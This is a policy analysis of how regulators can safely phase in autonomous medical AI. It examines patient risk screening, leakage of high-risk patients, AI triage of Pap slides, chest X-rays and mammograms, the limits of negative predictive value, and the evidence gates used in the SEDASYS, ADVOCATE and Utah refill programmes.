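The errors also tend to understate risk. In *Mind the gap* (El youzouri, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), surgeons and anaesthesiologists in Frankfurt independently rated the same 684 patients. The surgeons put 69% of them in classes I and II, while the anaesthesiologists put 47% there, and agreement between the two groups was low (κ = 0.25). Trainees made nine-tenths of the surgeons' ratings, and surgeons at that hospital don't normally use the scale, so more practice would probably narrow the gap. It's also not obvious that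 the anaesthesiologists were right. Their κ with a panel of senior doctors from both specialties was only 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the surgeons.

The largest of these studies comes from Singapore, where surgeons routinely record an ASA class when they book an operation. Kwa, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Discordant American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification between anesthesiologists and surgeons*, analysed 46,284 patients and found a weighted κ of 0.53, which they describe as moderate. Anaesthesiologists put 10,985 patients in class III or IV, but surgeons had put 6,736 of them in class I or II. If the anaesthesiologists were right, a screening rule that relied on the surgeons' ratings would have caught only 39% of the patients it was meant to exclude.

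Patients whom the surgeon rated healthier than the anaesthesiologist did were more likely to die within 30 days than patients whom both rated the same. But the first group also had more heart disease, strokes and diabetes, which the researchers deliberately did not adjust for, so the result doesn't show that the surgeon's lower risk rating harmed anyone.

Endoscopists may classify patients more accurately than surgeons filling in a booking form, because they know the class will determine how they sedate the patient. But they could also be less accurate, since a doctor who wants to use the machine has a reason to call a borderline patient class II. Routine records wouldn't reveal either effect. Virginia Mason's doctors reported that 1.4% of their SEDASYS colonoscopy patients were in class III, but that figure could include only patients whom someone had labelled class III.

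### How a small leak can do most of the harm

Suppose 10,000 people come forward for treatment by an autonomous system, and 20% of them, or 2,000, are truly high risk. A screening rule catches 90% of these. It therefore excludes 1,800 and lets 200 through, along with the 8,000 low-risk patients. (Assume for now that it never excludes a low-risk patient by mistake.)

Fewer than 2.5% of the 8,200 people treated are high risk, but they could account for more than half of the serious events. If one low-risk patient in 1,000 suffers a serious event, against one high-risk patient in 20, the 8,000 low-risk patients would have 8 events and the 200 high-risk patients would have 10.

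High-risk patients who are wrongly classified as low risk suffer most of the harm whenever the ratio of their event rate to everyone else's exceeds the ratio of low-risk to high-risk patients treated. In this example, the AI treats 40 low-risk patients for every high-risk patient (8,000 / 200), and the event rate is 50 times as high in the high-risk group. The table shows how the result changes if the rule is better or worse, or if the difference in event rates is smaller.

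| High-risk patients the rule catches | High-risk patients treated | Their share of all events, if their rate is 10 times as high | Their share, if it is 50 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | 2% | 11% |
| 90% | 200 | 20% | 56% |
| 75% | 500 | 38% | 76% |
| 39% (surgeons' ratings in Singapore) | 1,220 | 60% | 88% |

A ratio of 50 is large, and for many treatments the true ratio will be nearer 10 or lower. For some other dangers, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, a drug can cause birth defects only if the patient is pregnant, so every case comes from a patient the rule should have excluded.

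Leakage also makes the evidence unreliable. A study of 1,000 patients from the group in the worked example would include about 24 who were high risk, and they would have about one event among them. Investigators might blame the AI for that event when the screening was at fault or, if no event occurred, conclude that the screening rule was working.

Screening is harder when patients report their own history, and online prescribers depend heavily on these reports. Curology's *telehealth consent* tells people seeking weight-loss drugs that the clinician will "rely substantially" on what they report about their weight, medicines and medical history. Some patients will forget a condition, some will have one that was never diagnosed, and some will work out which answer would get them refused and give a different one. If 15% of the high-risk patients in the example leave out the fact that would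 exclude them, and the rule catches 90% of the rest, it catches about 77% overall. The number missed rises from 200 to 470.

Software can check some of a patient's answers against other records. Utah's refill trials, for example, verify the patient's identity and the original prescription, which makes it hard to invent a history of taking a drug. But pharmacy records won't show some other relevant facts, such as whether the patient became pregnant last month.

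### Why results from easy cases may not carry over

Better screening would reduce leakage, but it would make the treated group even less like the patients the regulator hopes to reach later. The same test or treatment can perform differently in a different mix of patients, which researchers call the spectrum effect.

Suppose software detects 98% of advanced cases of a disease and 70% of early ones. In a study where four-fifths of the sick patients have advanced disease, it finds 92% of cases. In a clinic where four-fifths have early disease, it finds 76%. Both figures are correct, but anyone who applied the study's figure to the clinic would expect the software to miss 8% of cases there, when it would miss 24%.

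Easy cases can also mislead because the humans who supply the correct answers are more reliable on them too. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, a study of AI that reads medical records, had three people independently score how much other illness each of 200 patients had. They agreed perfectly on the 50 healthy patients (ASA class I). On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.94 for class III and 0.88 for class IV. That is still good, but they only had to add up diagnoses, and agreement might fall more steeply for treatment decisions. If doctors disagree more about sicker patients, an AI's agreement with a single doctor will tend to fall in those patients even if the AI is no worse than the doctors. A high agreement rate in healthy patients is therefore weak evidence of how the AI will perform in the next, sicker group.

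### Starting where the need is greatest

A regulator could instead begin with seriously ill patients who have few alternatives. Heart valves that doctors insert through a blood vessel were first used in the sickest patients. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical projects, is taking a similar approach with AI.

ARPA-H's ADVOCATE programme is paying for AI agents that manage heart disease between clinic visits. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* justifies the programme on the grounds that more than 200,000 Americans a year die from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease and nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) defines the target population as people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack, and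 calls for the studies to include enough older adults. The agents are meant to change existing prescriptions on their own, which Utah's refill trials forbid.

In September 2026, ARPA-H announced that three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, had won awards under the programme to build AI agents for heart failure patients. Stanford University will build a second AI to supervise them, and Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the trials in health systems. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts.

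ADVOCATE still works in stages, but the stages differ in how the agents are tested rather than in how sick the patients are. The agents first treat synthetic patients that exist only as data, then simulated patients with medical records. They have to do about as well as cardiologists before health systems randomly assign real patients to an agent or to usual care and count hospital admissions and deaths. Clinicians must approve decisions in high-risk situations. The supervising AI can also stop a doubtful action and send it to a clinician.

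ARPA-H wants the agents' serious error rate below 5% after the first year and below 3% after the second. These are targets for tests, and would be alarming as rates in practice. If the 3% applied to each decision, an agent that made one decision a month for each of 10,000 patients could make 3,600 serious errors a year. Patient safety therefore depends heavily on how many of these errors the supervising AI and the clinicians catch.

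### Comparing the two strategies

The expected value of treating a group is the harm the AI prevents minus the harm it causes, both measured against the care those patients would otherwise get. The invented figures below illustrate the comparison for 10,000 people over a year.

| Group | Serious events without AI | AI prevents | AI causes | Net benefit | Net benefit if the AI causes four times as many |
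|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 20 | 2 | 1 | +1 | −2 |
| High risk, no specialist | 3,000 | 300 | 100 | +200 | −100 |
| High risk, good specialist care | 3,000 | 60 | 100 | −40 | −340 |

Whether the AI should treat a patient depends on the care the patient would get otherwise, as well as on the patient's risk. On these numbers, the AI causes 100 times as many serious events among high-risk patients as among low-risk ones, but high-risk patients without a specialist are still the best group to treat. The worst group is patients who are equally sick but already have a good cardiologist.

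The last column supports starting with low-risk patients. If the developers have badly underestimated the AI's error rate, a trial in these patients does little harm before they find out. This argument is strongest for a new kind of system whose error rate nobody knows to within a factor of four. It weakens as developers learn more from simulation and supervised use, which is the purpose of ADVOCATE's early phases.

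Trials also produce answers faster in sicker patients, who have more events. A randomised trial would need about 3,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3,000 events per 10,000 patients to 2,700, but about 740,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 18. A trial in low-risk patients can still show whether the AI is convenient and whether doctors agree with it.

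The high-need strategy has its own problems. High-need patients take more drugs and have more diseases at once, so their cases are harder. An agent also needs someone to hand those cases to, which is hardest where there is no cardiologist. Patients with poor alternatives may feel they have little choice but to accept an experimental system. ADVOCATE's trial sites also don't fully fit its justification. Kaiser Permanente plans to use the agents across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics, but many of its patients may already have access to a cardiologist, which would put them nearer the bottom row of the table than the middle one. Duke's sites include rural ones, so its results may be more informative about the patients ARPA-H has in mind.

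The argument for starting with high-need patients seems right for conditions like heart failure in places with no specialists, if the system has already done well in realistic tests and a clinician can step in quickly. Without those safeguards, starting with low-risk patients seems better.

### Who a low-risk rule leaves out

The people who lose access are mostly those who use the most medical care: older people with several illnesses, people whose condition is unstable, and pregnant women. In Utah's psychiatric trial, for example, the software can help only people who already have a prescription and are doing well on it, though the state says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. The ban on antipsychotics excludes most people with schizophrenia, and people who have never managed to see a psychiatrist have nothing to renew. State officials expect these groups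 to benefit indirectly, because clinicians who handle fewer routine refills will have more time for complex patients. This is plausible if clinics use the time that way.

Screening also excludes some low-risk patients by mistake. If the rule in the worked example turned away 10% of them, 800 people would lose access to the AI, four times the number of high-risk patients admitted by mistake. Tightening the rule to catch more high-risk patients would usually exclude more low-risk patients too. The harm to each excluded patient may be small if a human doctor is easy to reach. Utah's acne trial, for instance, must offer patients a free video or phone consultation with a physician at any hour.

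Patients excluded from a trial can remain excluded once the product is in use. SEDASYS, Nolla's acne software and Legion's refill software all exclude pregnant women, so their permitted use will produce almost no evidence about their safety in pregnancy. The SEDASYS trial also accepted only people whose first language was English. The FDA put no such limit in the indications, even though the machine judged sedation partly by whether patients responded to a spoken prompt.

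## Letting the AI pick out the low-risk cases

Some autonomous systems select low-risk patients themselves, without a doctor or questionnaire. They score every case, act alone on those with the lowest scores, and leave the rest to people. AutoPap, which reads cervical slides, has worked this way since 1998, and companies have since built software that does the same with chest and breast X-rays.

To set up such a system, developers run the software on past cases with known outcomes and choose a threshold score. The software then reports any new case scoring below the threshold as normal, without human review. A higher threshold saves more work but misses more disease. The two most important figures are the share of all cases the system releases and the share of diseased cases it releases.

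This approach does not depend on a surgeon's or endoscopist's opinion of the patient's health. But the same software does the job and decides which cases are easy enough for it. If it misses a tumour, it will probably give the scan a low risk score and release it, so the safeguard tends to fail in the same cases as the test.

### Cervical slides

The FDA first approved AutoPap in September 1995, according to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1995). The approval was for rechecking slides that laboratory staff had already read. NeoPath, the manufacturer, then sought approval for the machine to screen slides first. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against this and called for prospective studies comparing the machine with ordinary reading, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath ran a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, as Oncology NEWS International's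 *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported. In January 1998 the panel voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

Besides releasing slides, the machine selects at least 15% for a second human reading, according to the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), so some of the saved effort goes to more suspicious slides. The FDA later extended the permission to one type of slide prepared from cells suspended in liquid, but still capped unread slides at 25% and excluded slides marked high risk, according to a copy of the FDA record on PubAnnotation.

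By then NeoPath had merged with another company, and its machine eventually became FocalPoint. The British health service paid for an independent trial of FocalPoint and a rival, the ThinPrep Imaging System. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned slides from about 73,000 women in Greater Manchester to ordinary reading alone or to both ordinary and machine-assisted reading. In machine-assisted reading, the machine picks out 10 or 22 spots on a slide, depending on the system. A person looks at those spots and reads the whole slide only if one seems abnormal.

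Machine-assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of cancer or precancerous change serious enough to treat. This shortfall was larger than the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

Most of the shortfall came from the people using the machines. Reviewers re-examined 61 cases that only ordinary reading had caught. In 46 of them, they found abnormal cells in the spots the machine had displayed, which meant someone had looked at those cells and passed them. In the other 15, the machine hadn't displayed any abnormal cells, and FocalPoint had marked six of those slides for release.

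The slides that FocalPoint released were a smaller problem. FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) as needing no human review. Because staff read them anyway for the trial, the researchers could tell that it would have missed 10 of 321 serious cases (3.1%). A quick second look by staff would not have caught the four worst of these.

Eight of those ten cases were on slides that did not come from routine screening, such as those from women at a hospital clinic. Kitchener and colleagues say the FDA recommended using the machine only on routine slides. If the laboratory had done so, it would have released 3,740 slides and missed two of 222 serious cases. About one in 1,900 of the released routine slides came from a woman with serious disease, compared with one in 100 of the other released slides. Excluding the non-routine slides would have prevented four-fifths of the misses and reduced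 the number of released slides by less than a fifth. Adding an ordinary exclusion rule to a machine score can therefore work much better than using the score alone.

Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting machine-assisted reading. Laboratory staff could read 60–80% more slides a day with it, but the machines were expensive, and the cost per serious case found was almost the same with or without them. Staff also found the work more monotonous. The researchers were more hopeful about using FocalPoint only to release slides, which saved money, and they recommended further study. They added that testing for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, might one day clear most healthy women without anyone reading their slides.

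FocalPoint has stayed on the market. The FDA accepted a change of component supplier in July 2022 (FDA, 2022), and the manufacturer, BD, still advertises the option of leaving up to 25% of slides unread, the same limit as in 1998.

### Normal chest X-rays

In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that it finds free of abnormalities. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes ChestLink as the first approved imaging software to make diagnoses autonomously. It is certified in class IIb, the second-highest of Europe's four risk classes for medical devices.

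In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health preferred the terms "partial autonomy" or "fully autonomous normal reporting" to "autonomous", because ChestLink leaves every X-ray with a possible abnormality to a radiologist. The consultancy still considered ChestLink a significant breakthrough, and it checked the manufacturer's declaration of conformity and found it in order.

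Oxipit gives its ChestLink software autonomy in stages at each hospital. The company first runs the software on the hospital's old X-rays to see what share it could safely report. Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists then check the software's reports before it reports alone. Before certification, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision at several pilot sites, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*.

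Finnish researchers tested ChestLink on 10,000 chest X-rays from health centres in the city of Oulu. It had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, according to a company press release, *Oxipit Chestlink Autonomous AI Application Misses No Critical Findings* (2022). It left nearly all the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, but cleared only about a third of the normal ones because the developers had set a cautious threshold.

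The saving also depends on who is X-rayed. If 80% of a clinic's X-rays are normal, software with these figures would release about 29% of the total (36.4% of 80%). If only 30% are normal, it would release about 11%. AuntMinnie reported that Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at emergency departments and outpatient clinics around Copenhagen. Hospitals usually see sicker patients than health centres do, so the Finnish figures may be a poor guide to the saving there.

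The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Sectra now owns ChestLink, which still has its European certificate for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. A certificate allows a company to sell software for this use, but it doesn't show how many hospitals have moved past the supervised stage.

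### Breast screening with one reader or none

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, or breast X-ray. Software can save work by removing one reader or both. Researchers in Sweden tested removing one reader in the MASAI trial, and researchers in Spain tested removing both in AITIC. Both studies used Transpara, software from ScreenPoint Medical.

The Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

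The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The 12% difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial aimed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

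Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Most of the gain came from extra cancers found at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Combined with the sensitivities, those counts imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra tumours were probably growing too slowly to cause trouble within two years, and it will take longer to learn how many of the women benefited.

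Many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. The MASAI trial is good evidence for dropping the second reader on most scans, but much weaker evidence for dropping both readers, because a radiologist looked at every scan.

AITIC, in Córdoba, is more informative about unread scans. The researchers assessed mammograms from 31,301 women both by standard double reading and by a partly autonomous strategy. In the latter, scans that the software scored as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, only scans scoring above 7 were to go to human readers. Every scan also had a standard reading, so no woman had to rely on the software alone.

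| | Standard double reading | Partly autonomous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans that radiologists read | 100% | 36% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

There were about seven extra recalls for each additional cancer found, a yield similar to that of ordinary recalls. Detection improved only on standard two-dimensional mammograms. Allegretto (2026) reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several angles. The software still cut tomosynthesis reading by 65.5%.

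ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports 11 missed cancers with the AI strategy and 54 without it. That difference of 43 doesn't quite fit the detection rates, which imply that the AI strategy found about 31 more cancers. The company may have counted only some of the AI strategy's misses, perhaps those in the unread scans. It also reports that 91% of the cancers the AI strategy missed had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that most were hard to see.

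The AI strategy left low-scoring scans unread and gave radiologists AI help with the others. Leaving a scan unread cannot help a radiologist find a cancer in it, so the extra detection must have come from the AI help. A clinic could have that benefit and still read every scan. AITIC therefore supports the combined strategy over current practice, but leaving scans unread has to be justified by the work it saves and by how few cancers those scans contain.

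### Permission to leave scans unread

Radiologists can't simply adopt the Córdoba strategy with the same software, because neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. ScreenPoint says they cover the software only as an aid to physicians reading scans, and that nobody should manage a patient solely on its analysis. Vara's software, by contrast, has European permission to report normal mammograms by itself. Legal use depends on what a regulator has authorised each product to do, even when two products do much the same thing.

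Screening programmes can add their own rules. At the time of MAVARIC, for example, English guidelines recommended that staff read every cervical slide and then give each negative slide a second look of about 90 seconds. A laboratory following those guidelines could not have let FocalPoint release slides unread, even if the device's approval allowed it.

### Choosing the threshold

Norwegian data show how quickly the balance can change as the threshold rises. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied AI scores to 99,489 past screening examinations, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers (6.9 per 1,000). The table's last column is calculated from the study's figures.

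| Scans released unread | Share of all scans | Cancers among them | Cancers per 1,000 newly released scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 0.3 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 0.4 |
| Scores 1–7, plus 8–9 in women with denser breasts | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) | 1.9 |

The overall miss rate rises gradually, from 2.2% to 4.8%, but the final step is a poor tradeoff. It releases only about 6,200 more scans, and those scans contain 12 cancers. Whoever sets the threshold should look at the last group of cases it releases, because a small number of risky cases barely changes the average when most cases are very safe.

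A threshold that works well in one place may do badly in another. In an earlier retrospective study, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, releasing the lowest-scoring 70% of scans would have missed only 0.3% of the cancers found at screening. In Norway, releasing about the same share would have missed ten times as many. Differences in the software, the women screened and the X-ray equipment may all have contributed.

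Researchers also sometimes choose a threshold based on how much workload they want to remove. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, describes a simulation in which researchers set the threshold in advance to exclude about half the scans. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a screening programme would do better to decide first how many missed cancers it can accept.

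### What a high predictive value can hide

Companies often describe the safety of released cases using negative predictive value (NPV), the share of people with a normal result who don't have the disease. NPV can sound reassuring even when the software is poor.

Suppose 100,000 women are screened, and radiologists reading every scan would find cancer in 6 per 1,000, or 600 women. The software releases the lowest-scoring 60% of scans unread, and these contain 3% of the cancers:

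- Scans released: 60% of 100,000 = 60,000
- Cancers among them: 3% of 600 = 18
- NPV: (60,000 − 18) / 60,000 = 99.97%

More generally, if *p* is the share of women with cancer, *m* the share of cancers in the released scans and *r* the share of scans released:

NPV = 1 − (*m* × *p*) / *r*

Because *p* is so small in screening, the NPV stays close to 100% almost regardless of how well the software works. In the next table, the number of released scans stays at 60,000 and only the number of cancers among them changes.

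| How the 60,000 scans were chosen | Cancers missed | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Software that releases 3% of cancers | 18 | 99.97% |
| Software that releases 10% of cancers | 60 | 99.90% |
| Software that releases 30% of cancers | 180 | 99.70% |
| At random | 360 | 99.40% |

Picking the low-risk cases at random would give an NPV of 99.4%, but would miss 20 times as many cancers as the software in the first row. The NPV still helps a woman judge how worried to be about a normal result, but a regulator should pay more attention to the share and total number of cancers missed. In a programme that screened a million women a year, an NPV of 99.97% would mean 180 cancers on unread scans.

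The same formula shows why excluding high-risk people helps so much. If the software had the same *m* and *r* in a group with five times the cancer rate, it would miss 90 cancers per 100,000 scans. The NPV would fall only to 99.85%, so anyone watching that figure alone might not notice the extra missed cancers.

### How many cancers radiologists miss

Double reading also misses many cancers. In MASAI's control group, screening missed about 26%, counting those diagnosed in the following two years. Germany's screening programme found 69.9–71.7% of cancers with double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

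In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's software on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The software caught 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. Both figures are low partly because the follow-up was long, so some of those tumours were probably invisible or did not yet exist at the time of the scan.

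In the worked example, double reading would find 600 cancers. If that is 73.8% of the total, as in the MASAI control group, another 213 women have a cancer that radiologists would miss. Leaving 60,000 scans unread would add at most 18 missed cancers, an increase of about 8%. Using AI to help read the remaining scans would offset this if it raised detection in them by about 3%. In Córdoba, detection rose by 15% overall, even after subtracting the cancers in unread scans.

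The software would also have released the scans of some of the 213 women, because such software often gives low scores to cancers that radiologists miss. If it released half of them, about 125 of the 60,000 women with unread scans would have cancer, seven times as many as in the first calculation. The NPV would still be 99.8%. Double reading would not have caught the extra cancers, so they don't count against leaving scans unread, but a woman with an unread scan should know that her risk is closer to one in 500 than to one in 3,300.

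The strongest argument for leaving low-scoring scans unread is that radiologists find so few cancers for the time they spend reading them. In the example, a single reader who caught all 18 cancers would read 3,333 low-scoring scans for each one, which would take about 56 hours at a minute a scan. If most of these cancers are as hard to see as those in Córdoba, the reader might catch only half, at about 111 hours each. Among the 40,000 higher-scoring scans, one in 69 has a cancer. Where radiologists are scarce, they would probably save more lives by reading those scans or seeing women who already have symptoms.

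A health service with enough radiologists has less reason to accept missing the 18 cancers, and could choose the Swedish arrangement of one reader for most scans. Missed cancers may also differ in how likely they are to be caught later, which a simple count doesn't show. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, a colleague may spot it, or another radiologist may see it at the next screening. Software that gives a slow-growing tumour a low score may do so again two years later. Programmes could reduce this risk by sending each woman's scan to a radiologist at least every second or third round, whatever its score.

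### After people stop looking

Researchers could count the misses in MAVARIC and AITIC because people also read the cases that the machine would have released. In routine use nobody reads them, so a missed cancer goes undetected until the woman develops symptoms or has a later screening that finds it. Radiologists could check a random sample, but with 18 cancers in 60,000 scans, a check of 600 would usually find none. A programme can learn more by looking up the earlier score of every woman who is later diagnosed, although collecting enough cases would take a year or two.

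The scores can also drift. When the researchers tried Google's software on live cases at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from the earlier scans that they had to recalibrate the threshold. They weren't using the results to treat patients, so the shift did no harm. In an autonomous system, a new X-ray machine or software update that lowered every score could send thousands of extra scans below the threshold before anyone noticed.

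AutoPap's ceiling offers some protection against this, since the machine can release at most 25% of the slides however far the scores shift. But the ceiling does not help if a laboratory starts to receive slides from sicker women, because the machine could still release a quarter of them. A programme would need to monitor both the share of cases released and the amount of disease in the people it screens.

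According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the Córdoba researchers want continuous monitoring of the software's performance and an automatic check of image quality in place before clinics leave scans unread. The image check is needed because a radiologist who opens a blurred or badly positioned scan can ask for another, while software that has learned only to look for tumours may call it normal.

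## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A radiologist who rechecks 600 released scans and finds no cancer can be fairly sure that fewer than 0.5% of all released scans contain cancer. In the breast screening example, however, the true rate was 0.03%, so the software could get several times worse and still pass the same check.

Whenever regulators set the evidence required to pass a stage of approval, they have to choose which event to count and decide how often they can accept it. They can then calculate how many cases they need, which is often far more than they ask for.

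### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a system seriously harms a share *p* of the patients it treats. The chance that one patient escapes harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* patients all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if the cases are independent. A safe system will usually produce a clean record, but so will a fairly dangerous one if *n* is small. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

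(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 496 patients who had SEDASYS in its main trial, that limit is about one in 165.

| Cases without a serious event | Highest rate still plausible |
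|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A gate of 250 cases is good at stopping terrible systems. A system that harmed one patient in 20 would have almost no chance of getting through without an incident. But a system that harmed one in 1,000 would have a clean record 78% of the time, and if it then handled 100,000 prescriptions a year, it would seriously harm about 100 people.

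Showing that an AI system is no worse than a doctor takes many cases when serious harm is rare. If doctors cause serious harm once in 10,000 cases and the AI causes it twice as often, a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The rule of three also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that somebody would notice the harm. Both assumptions are doubtful when a trial starts with healthy people and doesn't follow them for long.

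### Reconstructing the SEDASYS figure

The FDA's larger SEDASYS study was meant to show, with 99% confidence, that breathing rescues happened no more than once per 1,000 patients, and it allowed at most one rescue in the whole study. The agency's summary doesn't show how it arrived at 7,430 patients, but the reconstruction below matches that number so closely that it is probably right.

The number of rare events in a large group approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If *μ* is the number expected, the chance of seeing none or one is e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ*). A two-sided 99% confidence interval leaves 0.5% at each end, so its upper limit, when one event has occurred, is the *μ* that solves:

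e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ*) = 0.005

The answer is *μ* = 7.43. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 to produce 7.43 expected rescues, the study needs 7,430 patients. (A one-sided 99% limit would have needed only about 6,640.)

A machine that needed a rescue once per 1,000 patients would pass this test only one time in 200, so the gate protected patients well. It was harsher on good machines than it looks. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the FDA required, the expected number of rescues is 0.743. The chance of two or more is:

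1 − e^(−0.743) × 1.743 ≈ 0.17

So this machine, though much safer, would still fail about 17% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a single rescue meant failure if investigators traced it to poor training. If they traced every rescue to poor training, the machine would fail 52% of the time. Even under the more lenient rule, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 14,000 to have a 90% chance of passing.

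The FDA could have made good machines less likely to fail the test by allowing more rescues and enrolling more patients. The table shows the results of the reconstructed method for other choices.

| Rescues allowed | Patients needed | Chance that a machine with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,298 | 41% |
| 1 (the FDA's choice) | 7,430 | 17% |
| 2 | 9,274 | 7% |

The study would have needed about 1,840 more patients to allow a second rescue while keeping the same protection against a bad machine. A company should know the figures in the last column before deciding whether to pay for a study. A regulator should know them too, because patients also lose when a safe product fails by bad luck.

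### The gates in Utah's trials

The FDA planned to count an event close to actual harm. Utah mostly counts how often doctors agree with the software.

Utah's first trial began under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It allowed Doctronic's software to renew 192 listed drugs for twelve months, and it set out three phases:

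- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the software acts first and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of the cases the software escalated and a yearly review of outcomes.

Under the agreement, physicians must review all the decisions for the 1,000 patients in the second phase. Some accounts leave out most of this phase. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes sampling of about 10% starting as soon as the first phase ends, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two.

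The agreement requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists send a renewal back to a doctor, but it sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The Utah Office of AI Policy says a tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before its supervision is reduced, and Doctronic needs the office's approval to move to phase two. But the only fixed number Doctronic itself must meet to advance is a count of cases, so the agreement would not automatically have held it back even if physicians had rejected a third of its renewals.

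Utah now requires each group of medications to reach 250 filled prescriptions before that group can advance, instead of 250 across the whole programme. Under the old rule, prescriptions for allergy pills could have helped qualify the software to renew blood thinners by itself.

The new rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The agreement's drug list has nine classes. If each class counts as a group, physicians will review at least 250 prescriptions per class, or 2,250 in total, before the whole list can advance. But the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug. Most would probably be for common statins and blood-pressure pills, so a riskier drug in the class could become eligible for autonomous renewal after physicians had reviewed only one or two prescriptions for it, or none.

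Besides removing flecainide and butalbital, officials proposed extra safeguards for some individual drugs. For three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a physician visit at around day 90, and current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's defense of the drug list, which is that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

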